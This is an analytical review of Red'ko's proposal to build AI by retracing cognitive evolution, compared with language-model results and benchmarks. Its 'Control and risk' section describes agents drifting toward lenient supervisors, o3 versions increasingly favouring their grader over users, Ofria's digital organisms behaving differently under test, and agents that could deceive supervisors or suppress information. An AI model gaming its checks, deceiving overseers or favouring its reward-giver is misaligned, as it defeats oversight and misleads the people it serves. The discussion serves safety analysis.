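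The first half of the proof is a matrix multiplication method that reaches exponent 9/4, which OpenAI released in October. Rafael Pass then proved the same bound independently, and Shpilka (2026) explained OpenAI's method for specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The second half shows by contradiction that no method can do better. If a faster method existed, one could use it repeatedly to compress networks that check whether the words in a list are all different, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows. OpenAI formalised the result in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. Lean treats modus ponens as a basic operation, applying a proof of "A implies B" to a proof of A to get a proof of B. The system that found this argument was therefore doing the mathematician's half of Red'ko's diagram, without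 anyone having first built a working model of the dog.

| Route | Starting point | Order of stages | Test of progress | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red'ko | Inherited reflexes | Follows evolution, with logic last | None stated | Small simulations, mostly of steps 1 to 3 |
| Voss | Engineered learning from sense data | Animal-level cognition, then language and logic | Acquiring new skills and concepts | Demonstrations, then call-centre products |
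| Adams and colleagues | A newborn child's abilities | Left open | Tasks in seven scenarios | A framework for comparing systems |
| Training on text | Human writing | Language, then reinforcement learning | Benchmarks and open problems | Proofs of open theorems |

One success of this kind is enough to show that a machine can reach deduction without following Red'ko's sequence. An engineer who wants a machine that reasons no longer has a strong reason to begin with the reflexes of simple organisms. A defender could point out that language models use mechanisms from the sequence, since they learn from reward and from errors in prediction. Reinforcement learning also draws partly on research on animals. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, two of its founders, published a model of Pavlov's conditioning in 1982, which Red'ko cites. This is a small example of a science of behaviour supplying methods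 to engineers, as his microelectronics analogy predicts. But Barto and Sutton took the idea from the study of how animals learn, and did not need an account of how one kind of learning evolved into the next.

A better defence of Red'ko's proposal is that evolved minds wrote the training text. A network does not have to invent numbers, implication or proof when millions of pages already use them. The matrix theorem therefore shows that a machine can pick up deduction from people who have it, but not how deduction arises where nobody has it yet, which was Red'ko's scientific question. This defence is limited because the system did more than repeat what people had written. Many specialists expected the answer to be 2, and the proof was new. People also learn formal logic from teachers and books, so learning it from others does not make the reasoning less real.

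Red'ko's older question, why logic applies to nature, remains unanswered. The matrix theorem doesn't help answer it, because the theorem holds whatever the physical world is like. When a language model answers a physics question correctly, it relies mostly on the work of people who tested their theories by experiment, and this doesn't explain why their mathematics worked.

### Failures on easy questions

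If these systems had skipped something important, they should be weak at things animals do well, and there is some evidence that they are. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text.

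That supports Red'ko less than it might seem to. Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions to expose models' errors, and kept one only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. The 73% describes how failures are distributed within that collection, not how badly models see in general. The two examples also go beyond what animals do. A dog can see the mugs and the sign, but it cannot read, understand the question or count on request. These tasks connect sight to language, which comes last in Red'ko's sequence.

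Two other benchmarks test abilities closer to those of animals. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by models at tasks of intuitive visual judgement. In 53% of cases the model misperceived something visible, in 41% it failed to infer something the picture only implied, and in 5% its abstract reasoning was at fault. The errors included misjudging which way something faced or what someone intended, both of which dogs can judge fairly well.

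*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image, which people solve by looking from place to place. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Newer models have replaced those tested, but the gap was very large. This gap suggests a use for Anokhin's cycle of prediction, action and comparison, from Red'ko's step 4, because people do something similar with their eyes when they look for a hidden edge. But an engineer could build such a cycle into a language model without going through steps 1 to 3.

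Other results do not fit the idea that models lack a foundation in perception. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly judged which objects were closer or further to the left 94.2% of the time, against 87.2% for people. On whether objects lay within a given distance, the model scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions, but the model had no built-in geometry, and judging distance is surely an animal ability. Models' weaknesses also vary widely between perceptual tasks. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed 61.8% of the counting questions in each of three runs, compared with 24.6% of the contour-recognition questions.

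These results give researchers good reason to work on perception. To support Red'ko's order of stages, someone would have to build a system up from animal abilities and show that it does better on the same tests, which nobody has done.

### Recent arguments for evolved systems

A few researchers still argue for something like the evolutionary route. Serov (2026), in *Evolving Cognitive Architectures*, proposes an agent that starts with no knowledge of its world and builds its own mental functions from a small "functional core". Serov doubts that language models can lead to such an agent, because they learn from fixed data even though the world keeps changing, and because they start with a ready-made set of symbols, which an autonomous agent should form from what it senses. Despite the word "Evolving" in its title, the paper is mainly about how one agent develops after birth, and in that respect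 it is closer to the 2012 roadmap than to Red'ko's proposal.

*Back to Evolutionary Intelligence* (2024) also recommends "hybrid evolving systems", in reply to a book by Landgrebe and Smith that argues AGI is impossible.

In *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020) address a weakness of Red'ko's simulations, whose agents live in worlds where simple rules are enough. They ask what kind of world would make more advanced abilities worth having. They draw on human behavioural ecology, which studies how environmental conditions shaped human behaviour, and particularly on hypotheses about the changing climate of East Africa's Rift Valley. On their account, an unstable climate changes the supply of food and the danger from predators. This favours adaptable individuals and cooperative groups, which develop tools, language and social norms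 that make the environment more complex again.

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier advise modellers who want a simulation to produce learning to make its environment change noticeably between generations but slowly within one, because an environment that stays the same favours inborn behaviour. Red'ko's lizards fit this account, since their temperature cycle never changed and their learned skill soon became inborn. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier acknowledge that human ecology is only one of many possible guides for AI. They concentrate on what made humans different from other species, which Red'ko leaves to his last step, and do not ask modellers to start from bacteria.

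Red'ko seems to have had little influence on this work. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier start from behavioural ecology and reinforcement learning, and Serov from developmental psychology and the theory of signs. Red'ko's *Modeling of cognitive evolution as a perspective direction of investigations* proposed the subject as a new field on the border of biology and mathematics, and the Russian index Math-Net.Ru lists one paper that cites it.

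## Control and risk

Red'ko proposes to build agents that need food, security, offspring and knowledge, and eventually to make them as intelligent as people. He does not discuss whether people could control them. The subject is absent from the 2007 chapter in the volume edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, his 2006 and 2010 papers, his earlier essay on the origin of thinking, and his 2022 slides with Sokhova. In these texts, "control" means an agent's control of its own behaviour or, in Turchin's scheme, one level's control of the level below, and "safety" means the agent's own safety from predators.

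The 2006 paper gives four reasons to pursue this research. The last is social: the work would spread a scientific outlook and raise the prestige of science. In another set of slides, *На пути к исследованию когнитивной эволюции* ("Towards the study of cognitive evolution"), Red'ko opens with four tasks for humanity: finding a way to a world state, improving understanding between countries, developing a scientific outlook, and working out a scientific basis for world disarmament. He puts cognitive evolution under the third. He was therefore thinking about at least one danger to humanity, war, but the list does not mention AI.

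In an undated early paper, Red'ko comes a little closer to discussing risk when he writes that people who build AI systems should want to know where a given "intellectual" method applies and why it arose in biology. An engineer who knew what problem a method had evolved to solve would have some idea of where it might fail, which would be useful for safety, but Red'ko doesn't draw that conclusion.

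According to *AGI groups and workshops in Russian*, a 2020 announcement, Russian-speaking researchers discussed the ethical, legal, social and "existential" issues of AGI in online groups and had begun to hold weekly seminars. The announcement lists five speakers and a moderator for the next seminar, but not Red'ko.

The omission is understandable for most of Red'ko's work, because his aim was mainly scientific and a simulation of 200 agents on a line of cells doesn't need a safety plan. But the programme's final goal is human-level intelligence, and other contributors to the 2007 volume were already worried about that. Hugo de Garis, whose chapter describes neural modules evolved in hardware, had published *The Artilect War* (2005), which predicts a war over whether to build machines far more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on "Friendly AI", his term for AI that would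 reliably be good for people. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he warned against expecting an AI to have human motives. He argued that people favour themselves and resent being controlled because natural selection shaped their ancestors that way, and that an AI would have such tendencies only if something put them there. Red'ko's design might produce them, because it also relies on evolution.

### The supervisors of the Web agents

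The closest Red'ko's work comes to human oversight is a suggestion in the 2007 chapter for using his Web agents in business. Each company would have its own population of agents and a supervisor. The supervisor would give the agents tasks, such as forecasting a market or finding a good partner for a joint project, and reward or punish them. The tasks could become harder over time, which Red'ko expected to produce more intelligent behaviour.

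Red'ko offers this as a practical application, not a safeguard. It would be a weak safeguard because rewards train only the network an agent uses to solve tasks. A supervisor can influence an agent's choice to work, mate or move elsewhere on the internet only indirectly, because agents that earn less energy tend to leave fewer offspring.

The agents can also move between companies. If one company's supervisor checks answers carefully and another's rewards anything that sounds plausible, agents that move to the second company will receive more reward and leave more offspring. The population will then drift towards the lenient supervisor without any agent understanding why. Red'ko does not say whether a company could stop its agents from leaving or other companies' agents from entering. His agents also tell each other about conditions in different places, which competing companies might not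 want.

The agents' work is also hard to judge. A supervisor can't check a market forecast until the market has moved, and may never learn whether a different partner would have been better. Rewards given before the outcome is known would go to answers that look good. This problem gets worse as the tasks get harder, and Red'ko hoped to make the agents more intelligent by giving them harder tasks.

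### Needs as goals

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently advanced AI with almost any goal would try to protect itself and acquire resources, because it would need both to reach the goal. The third step of Red'ko's proposal gives agents energy, security and reproduction as needs in their own right, so they would seek energy and security without having to work out that these serve another goal.

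Researchers choose which needs to include in the models, but selection increasingly determines how much each one counts. In the 2001 model, the researchers set R₀ and R₁, the resource levels behind the motivations for food and reproduction. In Red'ko and Sokhova's 2022 model, both values evolve, along with the other motivations. Safety emerged as the priority when food was plentiful, and reproduction when it was scarce, without anyone choosing these priorities.

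This is harmless on a grid, but it would be awkward for anyone who wanted the agents to put something else first, such as a user's instructions. Adding obedience to the list of needs would not be enough, because selection will reduce its weight if obeying uses up resource without improving an agent's chances of leaving offspring.

Red'ko was also interested in a goal that does not come from any task. In his slides he cites the biologist V. A. Nepomnyashchikh, who holds that animals always seek a balance between new, unpredictable stimulation and predictable results, whatever problem they are solving. The two men had begun to model this in zebrafish exploring simple mazes, with the long-term aim of connecting it to the creativity of scientists. An artificial scientist built along these lines might well be more inventive, but it would also have reasons to explore that its users had not given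 it.

Simulated evolution can produce results far from what the experimenter intended. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected dozens of cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, from the 1990s, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving, such as walking, and scored them by their average speed over a short life. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over. The collection consists of anecdotes that researchers thought worth telling, so it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. The cases do show that it happens with very simple organisms, in worlds that the experimenter designed.

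Hendrycks (2023) applies the same reasoning to the AI industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection can occur without DNA wherever there is variation, inheritance and differences in success. Hendrycks argues that companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will copy and extend the AIs that serve them best, and that over time this will favour systems that are good at gaining influence and deceiving people. Red'ko's Web agents meet all three conditions by design: their genomes mutate, their offspring inherit them, and some agents earn more than others. However, Hendrycks does not measure the predicted effect, and the conclusion depends on what the environment rewards, since breeders can also select for friendliness. In the Siberian fox experiment that Trut (1999) describes in *Early Canid Domestication*, researchers bred only from the tamest foxes, and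 by the sixth generation some pups whimpered for human attention and licked people's hands.

Hendrycks's remedies include careful design of an AI's motivations. Red'ko's models would at least give a designer a starting point, since they represent motivations as separate quantities. A population of Web agents would also need something like the fox breeders' rule, with supervisors choosing which agents reproduce, whereas in Red'ko's model energy determines this.

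Two features of his programme reduce the worry. If modellers leave out mutation and selection, as he allowed in the earlier essay, nothing in the model pushes the agents' goals in a direction the modellers didn't choose. An engineer could also borrow a mechanism from a model of a dog without copying the dog's hunger.

Such borrowing has limits, because the needs drive both Anokhin's cycle of prediction and action and the learning in step 3. An engineer who removes hunger has to replace it, most obviously with a score for doing the task well, which reintroduces the supervisor.

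*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it would follow. Later versions increasingly favoured what the grader wanted. The study covers only one model in one training run, and o3 has no biological needs such as hunger or reproduction. But the result suggests that removing those needs does not remove the problem, since training on rewards can itself make a system favour whoever gives them.

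### Reading an agent's motives

Red'ko's programme goes in stages, each stage is a closed simulation, and the agents' needs are explicit. Researchers could therefore study the motives of a simple agent thoroughly before building a more intelligent one, and mistakes along the way would waste only computer time. This is the best safety argument for his approach, though he does not make it himself.

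With the simplest agents, anyone who can read the four genes can predict when an agent will take a risk. For example, suppose an agent in the 2022 model used the motivation formulas of the 2001 model, with R₀ = 10,000 and R₁ = 5,000. If its resource were 3,000, its motivation would be 0.7 to eat and 0.6 to reproduce. It would run from a predator in the next cell if its motivation for safety were 0.8, but stay and eat if that motivation were 0.65.

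The model that A. G. Koval and Red'ko published in 2012, also in the slides, is nearly as clear. They fixed the order of the agent's needs themselves, with food first, then safety, then reproduction. The agent learns a weight for each rule of the form "in situation S, do action A", and the weight goes up when the rule helps with the leading need. A researcher can print out the whole list of rules and weights.

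The systems in Red'ko's papers get harder to read as they get larger.

| System | What determines its behaviour | What researchers learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with four needs (2022) | 4 genes | The strength of each motivation |
| Agents on a line of cells (2001) | 63 connection weights | Three rules and how motivation governs them, worked out mostly from the agents' actions |
| Food-finding agent | 80 possible rules | Which action it usually takes in each situation |
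| NOMAD, the robot with a simulated brain | About 1.4 million connections | Some neurons that respond to places, and causal links between regions |

The NOMAD researchers studied the activity of 50 regions of the model brain in detail and found neurons that were active only when the robot was in a particular part of the room. This is useful to know, but it is not nearly enough to list what the robot will do. NOMAD was also learning only to find a platform and avoid walls.

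Even in the smallest model, reading the genes only shows what the agents are like now. A researcher who examined the 2022 population while food was plentiful would find agents that put safety first. If food then ran short and evolution continued, their descendants would have other priorities. Stopping evolution before using the agents would prevent this, but it would not prevent changes from what they learned afterwards.

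Tests can fail too, as in a case that Lehman and colleagues retell. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent mutations from making them copy faster. He measured how fast each new mutant copied in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The copying rate levelled off for a while, then began to climb again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. When Ofria made the inputs random, like those in the main environment, organisms evolved that used the faster method only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

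Selection had removed every program that copied itself quickly in the test, so the survivors copied slowly there without any awareness of being tested. The episode also supports the case for closed simulations. A company that saw only its agents' test results would have missed the problem, but Ofria noticed it from the copying rates in the main population and could take the programs apart to see what they were doing.

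By step 4, explicit needs have lost most of their advantage. A "dog-level" agent still has a short list of top-level needs, but its behaviour depends on predictions and memories stored in learned connections. In Red'ko's 2006 outline of the Animat Brain, the agent keeps whichever randomly generated functional systems best serve its current goal, so it would acquire intermediate goals that no one had written. A researcher could see that its need for energy was high without knowing whether it expected to get that energy by solving the supervisor's problem or by making a wrong answer look right. Only an agent that predicts the results of its actions can plan such a deception, so inspection becomes harder at the same step that it starts to matter.

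At step 5 the agents have language, and a researcher could ask them what they want. But they would have learned to communicate in a society where each agent has its own resource to protect. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested a small version of this in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, using robots that competed for a food source and could emit blue light that others could see. At first the robots flashed at random, and because they gathered at the food, the light was brightest there and led others to it. Within a few generations selection favoured robots that revealed less, though they never stopped signalling completely. Marocco and Nolfi's robots, which shared a task, had evolved signals that helped the group. A modeller could try to encourage honest communication at step 5 in the same way, by giving the agents a common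 interest, but by then they would have spent four stages looking after their own resources.
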